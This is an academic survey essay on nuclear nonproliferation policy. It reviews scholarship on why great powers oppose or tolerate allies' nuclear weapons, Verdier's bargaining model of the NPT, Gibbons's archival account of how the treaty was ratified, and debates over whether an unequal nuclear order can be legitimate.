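Matthew Kroenig's *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism* (2009) gives a more exact reason why a powerful state might object to a friend's bomb. He argues that the harm a new nuclear state does to another country depends on whether that country can project conventional military power over it. A country that could send in an army loses much of its freedom to do so, while one that never could loses little and may even gain, because the new arsenal mainly constrains states stronger than its owner. This suggests why some governments help others get the bomb. Using a data set of sensitive nuclear transfers, Kroenig finds in *Exporting the Bomb* that the supplier's strategic position best explains who provides such help.

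The United States had no plans to invade West Germany, so losing the option to intervene can hardly have been its main worry there. Kroenig's remarks in the Cato Institute's *Exporting the Bomb* fit an ally better. A country with its own arsenal depends less on others for military protection, so a patron that provides protection loses influence over it. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly adds that proliferation forces a state with global reach to divide its attention among more nuclear powers, and that one new arsenal may encourage others. The reviewer also considers whether proliferation might relieve such a state of having to protect so many countries. Kroenig answers that the ability to project power is worth more than that relief.

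In a separate article, Kroenig used the great powers' policies from 1945 to 2000 to test this theory against a simpler one, that governments oppose their enemies' nuclear weapons and worry less about their friends'. Power projection explained the policies significantly better, but the friendship theory also had some support. This finding is weaker than Gavin's claim about friend and foe alike, since a state can seriously oppose its friends' weapons programmes and still oppose its enemies' more strongly.

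The United States did not treat all its allies alike either. The Ford administration pressed South Korea hard but did not push Japan as far as it could have towards a clear nonproliferation pledge, which Lanoszka attributes to diplomatic and possibly economic considerations. Japan has enrichment and reprocessing plants today. The comparison is imperfect because South Korea had a weapons programme and Japan did not, but American forces were based in both countries, so the ability to project power cannot explain the difference.

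### Threatening to leave

A patron may object to an ally building nuclear weapons and still be unable to stop it. Twelve of the twenty-seven states under American protection explored or pursued the bomb during the Cold War, as Miller (2016) notes in *Article Review 50*, his review of Gene Gerzhoy's work. They included states that hosted American troops and American nuclear weapons. That is more than one would expect on the usual account of alliances, in which a country under another state's nuclear protection should not need weapons of its own.

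Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that security guarantees may have to come with a threat. An exposed ally can't be sure that its patron will still protect it in twenty years, so it wants both the protection and a bomb in reserve. If the patron only reassures it, the ally can pursue both. If the patron threatens to withdraw its forces should the ally seek a bomb, the ally has to choose. An ally that depends heavily on the patron's army will keep the protection, while one that can defend itself may choose the bomb. The patron must also promise to stay if the ally complies, because an ally that expects to lose its protection either way has a strong reason to arm.

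Lanoszka doubts that threatening to abandon allies stops them from seeking nuclear weapons, because fear of abandonment may be why they want the weapons. Gerzhoy answers that the patron also promises to stay, but that promise is harder to believe when the patron has just talked of leaving. Lanoszka thinks economic and technological dependence gives a patron better leverage, because the patron can withhold trade or reactors without making the ally feel less safe.

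West Germany is Gerzhoy's main case. In 1956 newspapers reported, without good grounds, that the United States was about to cut its forces. The reports alarmed Bonn so much that it joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle ended the project when he returned to power in 1958. Hundreds of thousands of American troops were in West Germany when Bonn joined. Miller calls the American commitment perhaps the strongest in the country's history, and says that reassurance alone should have worked in cases like this if it could have worked anywhere.

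Kennedy was willing to consider going further. In September 1962 he told the British defence minister that if the Germans began a weapons programme, the United States would have to reconsider keeping forces in Europe and "might even have to 'haul out'" (Wilson Center collection). He was speaking to the British, but in 1963, when West Germany was drawing closer to France, Washington threatened Bonn itself with abandonment. It also offered Bonn a place in a planned fleet, the Multilateral Force, as an inducement. Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister that one reason for the fleet was to make it harder for the West Germans to press for nuclear weapons of their own. In February 1963 the West German defence minister assured Kennedy that there would be no nuclear "adventures", alone or with the French.

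The Johnson administration later abandoned the fleet, and Miller observes that Bonn then showed interest in nuclear weapons again. Gerzhoy had emphasized assurances in the form of troops and military consultation. The German reaction suggests that a share in controlling the weapons mattered too, and Miller complains that the theory does not specify how much assurance is enough. By 1966 American intelligence judged that West Germany could produce enough fissile material for a weapon within two years, according to the National Security Archive. American officials did not think that Bonn was planning to build one. The National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), an American briefing paper for Adenauer's funeral, attributes Bonn's hesitation over the NPT to reluctance to give up the option permanently while Moscow still blocked German reunification.

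The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* describes how officials in Bonn disagreed over whether to join the treaty. Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger never approved it. His successor, Willy Brandt, took office after the 1969 election, and West Germany signed that November.

Gerzhoy credits American coercion and assurance with this outcome. Lanoszka thinks that coercion played a less direct part and that domestic politics drove the final choice. The timing of the signature supports Lanoszka, because West Germany depended on American troops just as much under Kiesinger as under Brandt, but only Brandt's government signed. Dependence may better explain why no German government tried to build a bomb after 1958, but the evidence for this is also weak. American intelligence found no sign of a national weapons programme in 1963, and Lanoszka concludes that West Germany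 never intended to acquire the weapons. With no programme to stop, American threats may at most have discouraged politicians from starting one. West Germany kept its enrichment and reprocessing technology and did not ratify the treaty until 1975.

Miller also asks why an ally that could foresee the coercion would start a weapons programme. It may hope to keep the work secret or to trade it for a firmer security guarantee. For West Germany, he draws on his own study of sanctions to suggest a simpler explanation, that the United States had no credible reputation for enforcing nonproliferation until the 1970s. If he is right, an exception for one ally can do harm even when no other state asks for the same terms, because the next ally has less reason to believe a threat.

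### Failures, trade-offs and favours

For Gavin and Gerzhoy, an ally's bomb may mean that American leverage failed. Washington encouraged even Britain, its closest ally, to give up its nuclear weapons or put them under American control, but Britain kept them. Washington can also postpone a nuclear dispute because it needs an ally for something more urgent. It did this with Pakistan, which had become the base for resisting the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's weapons programme, but "we will now set that aside for the time being".

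On this view, American officials would keep trying to limit the damage whatever their reason for making an exception. Rabinowitz and Miller found that they did so with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, pressing each to keep its weapons untested and undeclared. An arsenal that nobody has announced gives rivals less reason to respond in public. A patron doing a favour would apply little pressure beforehand, attach few conditions, and leave the arrangement in place after the need for it had passed. By that standard Pakistan was a trade-off, since Washington cut off aid in 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan. But the concession, which Washington meant to be temporary, had lasted a decade, and by its end Pakistan had permanently gained the ability to build a bomb.

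Nuti accepts that Washington consistently wanted to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. He thinks Gavin dwells too much on that continuity and too little on the exceptions, which are harder to explain. When nonproliferation conflicted with Cold War strategy, he writes, "the overall strategic priority clearly trumped the non-proliferation one". Nonproliferation became a higher priority after the Soviet collapse, when nothing more urgent competed with it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, more urgent concerns competed with it again, and the Bush administration made its nuclear deal with India.

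Nuti's objection is compatible with much of Gavin's history, because a goal that ranks second can still be a real goal. It is a stronger objection to the claim that inhibition was independent of containment. If Nuti is right, exceptions should become more common whenever the United States faces a serious rival and needs friends against it, however sincerely its officials oppose proliferation. Anderson and colleagues (2023) already see the foundations of American nonproliferation policy eroding.

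India is the hardest case for Gavin's view. The United States itself campaigned for the 2008 waiver, which has no end date. India's bomb was already decades old, so the waiver did not follow a recent failure to stop it. A defender of Gavin could call the deal damage limitation, because India opened some of its civilian plants to inspectors in return. But if inhibition also includes a permanent exemption that Washington sought for a new partner, Macdonald's question about what inhibition excludes becomes very difficult to answer.

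## The view that unequal terms are an efficient bargain

Coe and Vaynman's theory and Gavin's explain why great powers oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. They explain less well why the same powers offered some states little beyond a treaty, gave others troops and reactors as well, and left a few outside. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, attributes these differences to how much each state gives up by renouncing nuclear weapons, known as its compliance cost. A treaty generous enough to satisfy the most reluctant state would give nearly all the others more than they needed to join. Verdier argues that the nuclear powers do best by offering everyone a treaty with modest benefits, making extra deals with states that need more, and excluding those that ask for too much.

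### What a state needs in return

Verdier starts with two rival states that could each build a bomb at cost c. If only one arms, it ends with z − c and its rival with −z, where z measures the intensity of the rivalry. If both arm, neither gains an advantage and each ends with −c. If neither arms, both get 0.

With z = 5 and c = 1, a state gets 4 by arming and 0 by abstaining if its rival abstains, and −1 by arming and −5 by abstaining if its rival arms. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by arming whatever its rival does, but both do better if neither arms than if both do.

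In Verdier's model, the nuclear powers act as a single player and offer each state a contract. They reward a state for joining and impose sanctions if it stays out or if they catch it building weapons after it has joined. Under the NPT, the reward is access to civil nuclear technology, the sanction for staying out is loss of that access, and the sanction for cheating is referral to the UN Security Council. At first, states outside the treaty could still buy nuclear supplies if they accepted inspection of the particular plant being supplied. According to Verdier, the United States and the Soviet Union, which together controlled the supply of nuclear fuel until 1977, closed this loophole by insisting on safeguards over all of a buyer's nuclear activities.

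Suppose a state expects its rival to join and comply. If it does the same, it receives a. If it stays out and arms, it gets z − c and suffers the sanction d. It will join when a ≥ z − c − d, which can be rearranged as

a + d ≥ z − c.

If the rival stays out and arms instead, the state compares −z + a with −c − d, and the condition is the same. Only the sum of payment and sanction matters. A state that would gain 4 by arming will join for a payment of 4, under threat of a sanction of 4, or for any mix of the two that adds up to 4.

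A state that has joined may still cheat. Let q be the probability that inspectors miss a cheater. The cheater gains z − c and keeps the payment if nobody notices, but loses the payment and suffers s if caught. It will comply when its expected loss is at least as large as its gain:

(1 − q)(a + s) ≥ z − c.

If the chance of detection is one half and the gain from arming is 4, a and s must add up to at least 8 to deter cheating. If the powers give the state benefits worth 4, the sanction for cheating need only be 4. If they instead threaten outsiders with a sanction of 3 and give members benefits worth only 1, the sanction for cheating must rise to 7, because a member caught cheating has only 1 in benefits to lose. A regime that recruits by threats therefore needs harsher penalties or better inspections to deter its members from cheating.

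### One offer or several

An example with invented numbers shows why the nuclear powers might offer countries different terms. It leaves out sanctions for now. Three countries, A, B and C, each have a separate rival, and building a bomb costs each of them 1. Their rivalries have intensities of 2, 5 and 12, so they need payments of 1, 4 and 11 not to build one. Each renunciation is worth 6 to the nuclear powers.

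If the powers must offer everyone the same terms, they do best by offering 1. Only A joins, and they net 5. An offer of 4 also attracts B but nets only 4, because A now receives 3 more than it needed. Verdier calls this excess the "agent surplus". If the powers can tailor their offers, they give A 1 and B 4 and net 7. They leave C out because it wants 11 and its joining is worth only 6 to them.

Separate deals also take diplomats, lawyers and time. Verdier assumes that every deal has the same overhead and that a treaty counts as one deal no matter how many states sign it.

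| Offer | Who joins | Net gain without overhead | With overhead of 1 per deal | With overhead of 3 per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to everyone | A | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 to everyone | A and B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Separate deals with A and B | A and B | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 11 to everyone | A, B and C | −15 | −16 | −18 |

Once the overhead exceeds 2 per deal, the powers do better to offer everyone 1 and forgo B's renunciation, even though they value it at more than the payment B wants.

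Suppose there are ten countries like A, along with B and C, and the overhead is 1. Eleven separate deals net 41. A treaty that gives 1 to every member nets 49, and the powers can raise this to 50 by giving B an extra 3 in a separate deal. Verdier sees this combination of a general treaty, a few supplements and some outsiders in the nuclear regime. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco, which ratified the NPT quickly, would probably have accepted less than it offered. South Korea and Taiwan needed American promises and threats as well, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan needed mediation and money. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. India's condition for joining was that the nuclear powers disarm, and Verdier thinks they could not do so without weakening the guarantees that kept their allies from arming.

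This reasoning depends on strong assumptions. In the model, the powers know every state's z and c, so A cannot demand 4 by pretending to be as threatened as B. Each country also has only one rival, so leaving C out does not harm the rest of the regime. Verdier concedes that real rivalries are less simple, since Chile worries about both Brazil and Argentina. If C's bomb frightened B enough to raise its demand from 4 to 7, the powers would no longer gain by meeting it, and their total gain before overhead would fall from 7 to 5.

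### Who ratified, and how fast

Verdier tested the argument using the dates when states ratified the NPT. His main estimates cover 157 countries, of which 151 ratified, and exclude the five nuclear-weapon states. He used a Cox model, which estimates how a country's characteristics change its chance of ratifying at a given time if it has not already done so.

A country in an enduring rivalry (at least six militarised disputes over twenty years) had a 41% lower chance of ratifying at any given time than a similar country without one. A superpower's formal promise of defence raised the chance by 71%. Richer and more populous countries, which can more easily afford a bomb, were slower to ratify. American aid made little difference.

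These results point in the direction that the participation condition predicts, but the result on defence guarantees is fragile. In Verdier's first set of estimates, neither the threats a country faced nor the guarantees it had were statistically significant. Both became significant only after he controlled for membership of the Rio Pact, the defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries. Its members were much slower to ratify, despite American protection. The only explanation Verdier offers is a "love-hate relation" between Washington and the region.

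States may also have received security guarantees for reasons other than signing the NPT. NATO was almost twenty years old when the treaty opened for signature, and its members may have ratified early because they already had less need for a bomb. The political scientists Jo and Gartzke doubted the treaty's influence because they found that guarantees restrained weapons programmes while the number of NPT members made no difference. Verdier replies that such guarantees are part of the regime. But if every alliance counts as part of the regime, it becomes hard to tell a bargain over nuclear weapons from ordinary alliance politics.

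The dates also don't show whether members kept their promise. Libya, Iraq, Iran and North Korea all ratified, but Verdier lists all four as cheaters.

### Exclusion with punishment and exemption without it

In Verdier's model, the powers leave out the states with the highest compliance costs and also punish them. Punishing C will not make it join, but the threat of the same punishment lets the powers recruit A and B for less. Suppose the powers impose a sanction of 2 on any state that stays out, and ignore the cost that Verdier attaches to making threats. A now joins for nothing and B for 2, while C would still want 9. The powers gain 6 from A and 4 from B, for a total of 10, minus the cost of punishing C. If that cost is 1, they end with 9, compared with 7 without sanctions.

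The regime benefits the countries that join, even those that join under threat. A gets 0 and B gets 2, whereas without the regime each would be in an arms race and end with −1. The bargain is efficient for the nuclear powers and acceptable to its members, but it leaves the excluded states, C and its rival, worse off than if nobody had made it, because they suffer the sanction on top of their arms race.

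An exempted state also keeps its weapons, but nobody punishes it. Verdier's model has no such outcome because the powers impose the same sanction on every outsider and lose the same amount each time. Exemption makes sense only if punishing a particular state would hurt the powers unusually badly, perhaps because they need its bases or its army. Suppose C is such a friend, and punishing it would reduce the powers' total from 10 to 5. If they paid C the 9 it wants, they would lose 3 on that deal and end with 7. If they spared C, they would keep the full 10, as long as A and B still expected to be punished for staying out.

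A and B may decide that the threat was a bluff. If so, they will again want payments of 1 and 4. If the powers pay, the powers end with 7, no worse than if they had never threatened anyone. If the powers keep offering 0 and 2, both countries stay out and the powers gain nothing. The damage from sparing a friend depends on what other states conclude from it and whether the powers then offer them more.

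The years from 1977 to 1991, as Verdier describes them, resemble the worst of these outcomes. Carter exempted India from sanctions, and Reagan kept up military aid to Pakistan. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for thirteen years because the United States, Canada and Australia disagreed with several European exporters over sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. The powers did not offset the weaker sanctions with larger payments. Verdier estimates that states ratified the treaty at about half the rate of the years before and after. Ratifications picked up after the Gulf War of 1991 had exposed Iraq's secret programme and the suppliers had tightened their rules.

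He does not present this leniency as part of an efficient bargain. His equations imply that powers should pay more states to join when imposing sanctions is more costly, just as paying C is better than punishing it when punishment costs 5. Yet he tests the hypothesis that costlier sanctions leave more states outside. That follows only if the powers fail to adjust their payments, which is what he says happened. The estimate also compares whole periods, so it cannot separate the effect of sparing India and Pakistan from the effects of disputes among exporters or weak inspections. A state that wanted a reprocessing plant in 1978 may have cared more about France's willingness to sell it one than about Washington's leniency toward India.

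Verdier did not expect India's position to turn many other states against the regime, because he thought only a handful had as much to lose from complying as India did. He was answering scholars such as David Mutimer, who stressed developing countries' resentment of the division between nuclear haves and have-nots. But Verdier was writing when the regime still excluded India, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India a waiver that same year.

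### How Washington collected the signatures

Verdier's statistics show which countries ratified quickly but not what anyone offered them. Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2022) looked for evidence of such offers in American archives and in interviews with officials. *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* examines why states accepted three parts of the regime: the NPT, its indefinite extension in 1995, and the additional protocol. She concludes that American persuasion mattered more than security, fairness or domestic politics.

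In her account, the effort required depends on how "embedded" a state is in the American-led order, meaning how closely its interests and values match those of the United States. A message from an embassy may be enough for a highly embedded state. Less embedded states may need a personal request from the president or an inducement such as nuclear assistance, while adversaries face coercion, which often fails. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, had already argued that offering nuclear technology was an effective way to get states to join the NPT. Such offers could sway a government because, as Swango found, the United States still chose whom to help after accepting Article IV.

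Gibbons would expect a close friend of the United States with dangerous neighbours to sign the NPT readily, while Verdier would expect it to demand a lot in return. Israel is such a country, and it has never signed. Lauren Sukin (2023), in a review of Gibbons's book, gives it as an example of a highly embedded state that stayed out. Israel's refusal fits Verdier's theory, but the American response does not, because Verdier's model would have had Washington punish Israel for staying out. In *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), a debate with Gibbons about the book, Tom Sauer cites the historian Avner Cohen's description of an unwritten understanding between Richard Nixon and Golda Meir in 1969. Israel would not test a weapon or declare that it had one, and the United States would stop pressing it to sign.

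The book covers eleven decisions by five countries. Japan, Indonesia and Egypt appear at all three stages, Cuba only for the NPT and South Africa only for the extension. Shaw (2022), in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, praises the range of this selection. In 1995 Indonesia wanted the nuclear powers to commit themselves to a test ban, disarmament and security guarantees in return for extending the treaty. Washington split the non-aligned states by persuading South Africa not to support these demands, and the nuclear powers got the extension without making any legally binding commitment. By Sauer's count, seven of the eleven cases support Gibbons. American persuasion failed in three others, with Indonesia and Egypt in 1995 and with Egypt again over the additional protocol.

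Sauer disputes the remaining case, Cuba, which announced in September 2002 that it would join the NPT after refusing for more than three decades. Gibbons attributes the change to fear. Four months earlier, the American official John Bolton had accused Cuba of having biological weapons, while Washington was threatening Iraq over similar charges. Sauer finds no clear evidence that fear was the reason and points out that Cuba had energy problems and was interested in nuclear power. Gibbons replies that governments almost never admit to giving in to an enemy. She adds that Cuba joined several agreements at once, gave up an exemption from inspections it could have claimed, and held civil defence drills in the following months. Cuba's need for energy could explain why it joined the NPT but not why it held the drills.

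Nicholas Miller, another reviewer in the roundtable, questions Gibbons's claim that coercion is rare. The United States and Canada hinted that Japan might lose nuclear supplies if it did not ratify the treaty, and Egypt and South Africa also received threats. Sukin adds that the United States threatened to withdraw military support from South Korea. Gibbons largely accepts the point and now thinks that many of the tools she described were coercive, and that Washington threatens its friends in private and its enemies in public. A payment and a threat of equal size have the same effect on a state's decision, so Verdier's participation condition would be the same in either case. But governments that signed under private threats may be less attached to the treaty than those that signed in exchange for reactors.

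Gibbons also argues that the regime weakens when an American president cares less about it, as happened under Nixon and, to a lesser extent, Reagan. Miller replies that she shows lax policy towards particular countries but not damage to the wider regime, and asks whether Reagan's tolerance of Pakistan changed how any other state behaved. Gibbons answers that Japan and perhaps Indonesia would have ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty sooner if Nixon had pressed them. On Reagan, she mentions only Pakistan and Iraq, the countries he treated leniently, so she leaves Miller's question about other states unanswered.

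Verdier's dates give Gibbons little support. Ratification was fast under Nixon and slow from 1977, a period that includes the presidencies of Carter and Reagan, who both promoted universal membership, according to Gibbons. One possible explanation is that most of the early members needed little persuasion, so a president's indifference had little effect until only the harder cases were left.

The reviewers also think Gibbons gives the United States too much credit. Herzog (2023), in another review of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, notes that the Soviet Union played a major part in early ratifications, especially in Eastern Europe. He also argues that Gibbons defines security too narrowly when she rejects it as an explanation, because Egypt wanted American military aid and Japan received stronger defence assurances. Michal Onderco observes in the roundtable that she relies mostly on American documents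 and often lacks the other government's perspective. He adds that Washington would have struggled to secure the 1995 extension without European help, and Gibbons agrees that she should have emphasised this more.

S.M. Amadae, also in the roundtable, raises the case of Ukraine, which received security pledges from the United States and Russia when it joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state. Russia's 2022 invasion tests the value of such pledges. Verdier assumes that the powers keep their promises, but a security promise must hold for as long as the danger lasts, and a state that has given up its weapons cannot easily get them back if it fails. Verdier himself says that North Korea, Iraq and Iran accelerated their nuclear programmes as Soviet guarantees lost credibility and then ended.

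Non-nuclear states most often say they are owed disarmament in return for accepting unequal terms. Gibbons found little evidence that promises of disarmament had persuaded any state to join, yet she recommends that the nuclear powers now take it more seriously. Miller asks why disarmament should matter in future if it did not in the past. Gibbons replies that frustration has grown since the Cold War and that the United States will probably be less able to overcome it. Her main evidence of that frustration is the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members. However, those members routinely describe the treaty as a complement to the NPT.

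## The dispute over whether an unequal nuclear order can be legitimate

A government may sign an unequal treaty because others have paid, threatened or reassured it, as Verdier and Gibbons describe, and still think the treaty unjust. The order's legitimacy depends on whether states with fewer rights have good reason to accept it apart from fear and reward. Its defenders believe these states do, provided the nuclear powers carry out certain duties. Some critics reply that the nuclear powers have neglected those duties, and others that no duties could justify their privilege. The answer affects how to judge exceptions for friendly states, which may violate the conditions that justify the privilege or only slightly worsen an inequality that was wrong from the start.

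### Privileges that come with duties

Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, gave a classic defence of unequal rights among states in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Bull thought that states form a society with common rules even without a government above them, and that great powers do much to keep it orderly. In his view, they maintain a balance of power, control crises, limit wars and use their superiority to manage the quarrels of smaller states. In return, other states recognise that great powers have special rights. Bull thought this position required more than strength, and he did not count Nazi Germany as a great power in the full sense because neither its leaders nor other governments believed that it had such rights and responsibilities.

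On this reasoning, a great power might be right to tolerate a friend's arsenal if doing so helped keep the peace, but it would abuse its position if it did so only for its own advantage. In practice the two cases are hard to tell apart, because a great power can nearly always describe a useful ally as a source of stability.

William Walker, a British scholar of nuclear politics, applied similar ideas to nuclear weapons. He defined the nuclear order as "a managed system of deterrence and a managed system of abstinence" (quoted in *The Road to Prohibition*, Egeland's 2017 history of disarmament diplomacy). In the system of deterrence, a few recognised states keep nuclear weapons to prevent war, but rules and arms control agreements increasingly restrain them. In the system of abstinence, all other states give up the weapons in return for security, civil nuclear technology and other benefits.

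The systems of deterrence and abstention depend on each other. West Germany and Japan could abstain from building nuclear weapons because American deterrence covered them. Deterrence was easier to manage because so many states abstained, which kept the number of nuclear rivalries small. Letting one friendly state acquire nuclear weapons therefore strains both systems, since it adds an arsenal to manage and gives that state's rivals a reason to stop abstaining.

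Walker wrote that the traditional view treated the five powers' possession of nuclear weapons as "a temporary trust", and he considered the order committed to eventually eliminating these weapons. He also thought that no other effective and legitimate order was possible, and that the only alternative was a "highly conflictual and destructive disorder". These positions are in tension, because if every alternative is disastrous, other states have to tolerate the five powers' possession even when those powers ignore the conditions of the trust.

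### Nye's conditions

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had been in charge of nonproliferation policy in Carter's State Department, argued in 1985 that states could reasonably accept nuclear inequality. He compared it with the alternatives available at the time. Spreading the weapons more evenly would have made nuclear war more likely, and so, he thought, would an attempt at total disarmament. States without the weapons would suffer in such a war too, so they had their own reasons to prefer the unequal order. But its moral acceptability depended on conditions, and his book *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) sets out four:

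- The purpose of the weapons is limited to self-defence.
- Their owners take special care to reduce the risk of using them.
- The order preserves the independence of states and the other values it is supposed to protect.
- The owners take steps to reduce their reliance on the weapons.

None of the four conditions is explicitly about exceptions, but the second and fourth restrict them. An enforcer that lets a friendly country build nuclear weapons has to show that one more arsenal does not raise the risk of nuclear use. The exception also makes one more country reliant on these weapons, when reliance is supposed to be falling. The third condition restricts punishment, because invading a country to stop a weapons programme overrides the independence that the order exists to protect.

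Nye's list does not require an enforcer to treat similar states alike. Israel's arsenal could pass the first two tests if it is purely defensive and carefully guarded, however Washington treats Iran over its much less advanced programme. Favouring a friendly state is wrong on this account if it makes war more likely or damages something else the order protects. The moral verdict therefore depends on the factual question of whether exceptions spread.

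### Deterrence for some

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Later that year Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests in *Foreign Affairs* and called the existing order "nuclear apartheid". If nuclear deterrence kept the peace among the five powers and protected their allies, Singh argued, nobody had explained why it would be dangerous in Indian hands. He thought the indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995 had made matters worse by giving the five arsenals permanent legitimacy. India would accept global disarmament or an equal right to security, but not an order that permanently allowed only some states to rely on nuclear weapons.

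The comparison with apartheid is only partly fair. Black South Africans had no say in the laws that classified them, whereas governments chose whether to join the NPT, and India stayed out. But the NPT resembles apartheid in assigning rank by something a state can't change, the date of its first nuclear test, so no record of responsible conduct can move a country to the higher rank.

Singh's argument is stronger against Nye than against Walker. Nye needs a reason to think that new nuclear states are more dangerous than old ones, but in 1998 the United States and Russia had far larger arsenals than India, with many weapons ready to launch at short notice. Walker could answer that each additional nuclear state makes deterrence harder to manage, however responsible the newcomer is. That answer still puts states at a disadvantage simply because they developed nuclear weapons later than others.

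Singh's principle is also awkward for other critics of the order, because both global disarmament and a world in which every state that wanted the bomb had one would satisfy it. The Indian government could get most of what it wanted from special treatment for India alone, as the 2008 waiver later showed, and that would not help Brazil or Egypt.

### Consent under unequal power

Defenders of the order can point out that almost every state has joined the NPT. In *A Hegemonic Nuclear Order*, Nick Ritchie (2019) questions how much that consent proves. He takes his idea of hegemony from the Canadian scholar Robert Cox, who drew on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. For them, hegemony is an arrangement in which weaker parties broadly consent to their position, but the strong have shaped the choices, institutions and ideas that lead them to consent.

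Cox's theory has three parts, and Ritchie finds all of them in nuclear politics. The first is material power, which includes nuclear arsenals and the sanctions, sabotage and armed force that the United States uses against unwelcome programmes. The second is institutions such as the NPT and the IAEA, which make unequal power look like common rules and give dissatisfied states somewhere to bargain. The third is shared ideas that make the arrangement seem natural. According to Ritchie, the main ones are that deterrence by "responsible" states is necessary and stabilising, that the spread of nuclear weapons to other states is an unacceptable danger, and that nuclear energy is a route to national development.

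On this account, selective enforcement is a normal part of the order. Powerful states can choose which rules to invoke and when. Ritchie cites the sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme but not on Israel's, and the rewriting of the trade rules for India. He also argues that states' right to large nuclear energy programmes is conditional in practice, although Article IV of the NPT calls it inalienable. States can hardly leave the lower class either. When Ukraine was negotiating over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the early 1990s, it found that a state that hesitated to become non-nuclear risked being treated as a pariah.

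The Loop's *The Global South in a changing nuclear order* describes a similar pressure today. Brazil has a naval nuclear propulsion programme with French support and wants more cooperation with Russia on nuclear energy. It has complained of "explicit nuclear threats" in Europe and the Middle East without naming the states responsible. At a summit in July 2025, the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia and China, condemned strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, again without naming the attackers. The article attributes this restraint to dependence on major powers for infrastructure and defence, though diplomats also leave names out of joint statements to reach agreement.

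Ritchie's theory makes it hard to distinguish consent shaped by power from consent a government would have given anyway. If agreement counts as a sign of hegemony and protest counts as resistance to it, no behaviour could count against the theory. Gibbons's archival work helps in some cases by showing that Washington privately threatened Egypt and South Africa. Ireland, by contrast, was outside the American alliance system when it began campaigning at the United Nations in 1958 for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it later supported the treaty banning them altogether. American pressure can hardly explain its opposition to proliferation. A state can sincerely want few nuclear powers and still reject the claims of those that exist.

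Ritchie criticizes Walker for discussing how to manage the nuclear order without asking who gets to manage it and for what purpose. Anyone who equates order with compliance will see a state that contests the rules as disorderly, even if the rules are unjust. This is a fair objection to an account that ranks stability first, but it does not show that a more equal arrangement would have been as safe.

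### A promise that never falls due

Walker's defence relies heavily on the promise of disarmament, because it turns a permanent privilege into a temporary one. In *The Ideology of Nuclear Order*, Egeland (2021) argues that in practice the promise helps make the privilege permanent. He uses "ideology" to mean the "imaginary maps" with which people make sense of the world and act in it, and he doesn't accuse everyone who shares this ideology of dishonesty.

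Egeland reconstructs the ideology from five newspaper articles that four retired American officials, including Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, published between 2007 and 2013. The officials compared a world without nuclear weapons to a mountaintop too distant to see, though many readers took the articles as a bold call for abolition. Until abolition, they wanted the United States to keep a reliable deterrent, stop other states from getting the bomb and take a series of practical steps. Egeland notes that governments had been proposing most of those steps since the 1960s or earlier, with little result. A goal that remote is compatible with almost any policy. In 2017, for example, Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, rejected a treaty banning nuclear weapons on the grounds that it differed from Japan's own approach to "a world free of nuclear weapons".

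According to Egeland, two assumptions keep nuclear disarmament out of reach. The first is that states naturally desire the bomb, so some dangerous government will always be seeking it and responsible powers must keep theirs. Egeland responds that only a minority of states have ever pursued nuclear weapons. The second is that nuclear weapons automatically give their owners the power to deter and blackmail, so giving them up is always a sacrifice. His counterexamples are the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the Falklands War of 1982, in which Israel's and Britain's nuclear weapons failed to prevent attacks. Those wars show that nuclear weapons don't deter every conventional attack, but they provide little evidence about whether the weapons deter nuclear attack or an invasion of the homeland, which is what most defenders of deterrence claim.

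Egeland also counted 728 articles in the *New York Times* from 2017 to 2019 that mentioned nuclear weapons. Just over two thirds concerned Iran or North Korea, and only 30 mentioned programmes to renew the arsenals of the United States and other established powers. He takes this as a sign that journalists see the subject from the viewpoint of the powerful. However, the period was unusual because it included North Korea's largest nuclear test and the American withdrawal from the nuclear agreement with Iran.

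Few diplomats ever believed the promise of disarmament, but Egeland argues that it can still hold the order together because people go along with an arrangement they see through when they expect resistance to fail. Others deliberately protect the promise. Richard Butler, a former Australian ambassador for disarmament, warned that if the nuclear powers openly admitted they would never disarm, several countries would start weapons programmes and global political relations would break down. Egeland thinks Butler knew the promise was empty and considered it a duty to pretend otherwise.

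Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka, two scholars of international politics, direct a related criticism at the experts. In 2013 they gave the name "nonproliferation complex" to the network of government agencies, think tanks, campaign groups and university programmes that work to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Many of these organisations began by linking nonproliferation to disarmament by the great powers. When the powers refused to disarm, Craig and Ruzicka argue, the organisations turned to goals that the powers would support and pay for. The NPT was due to expire in 1995, and non-nuclear states could have threatened to let it lapse unless disarmament began. Prominent experts pressed for extension instead, and Craig and Ruzicka suspect they did so partly because they feared losing their funding and purpose. But Craig and Ruzicka infer this motive from the experts' interests, and an expert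 who feared a world without the NPT would have given the same advice.

Their gravest charge is that the experts, by treating nonproliferation as an indisputable good, gave the American and British governments a respectable reason to invade Iraq in 2003, and that few prominent members of the network openly opposed the war. Craig and Ruzicka accept that many of the war's supporters had other motives, and observe that hardly anyone in Washington or London demanded comparable action against North Korea, which actually built a bomb. This inconsistency makes it unlikely that concern about proliferation caused the war by itself, but it supports the claim that a strong state could use the rules as a justification when it chose.

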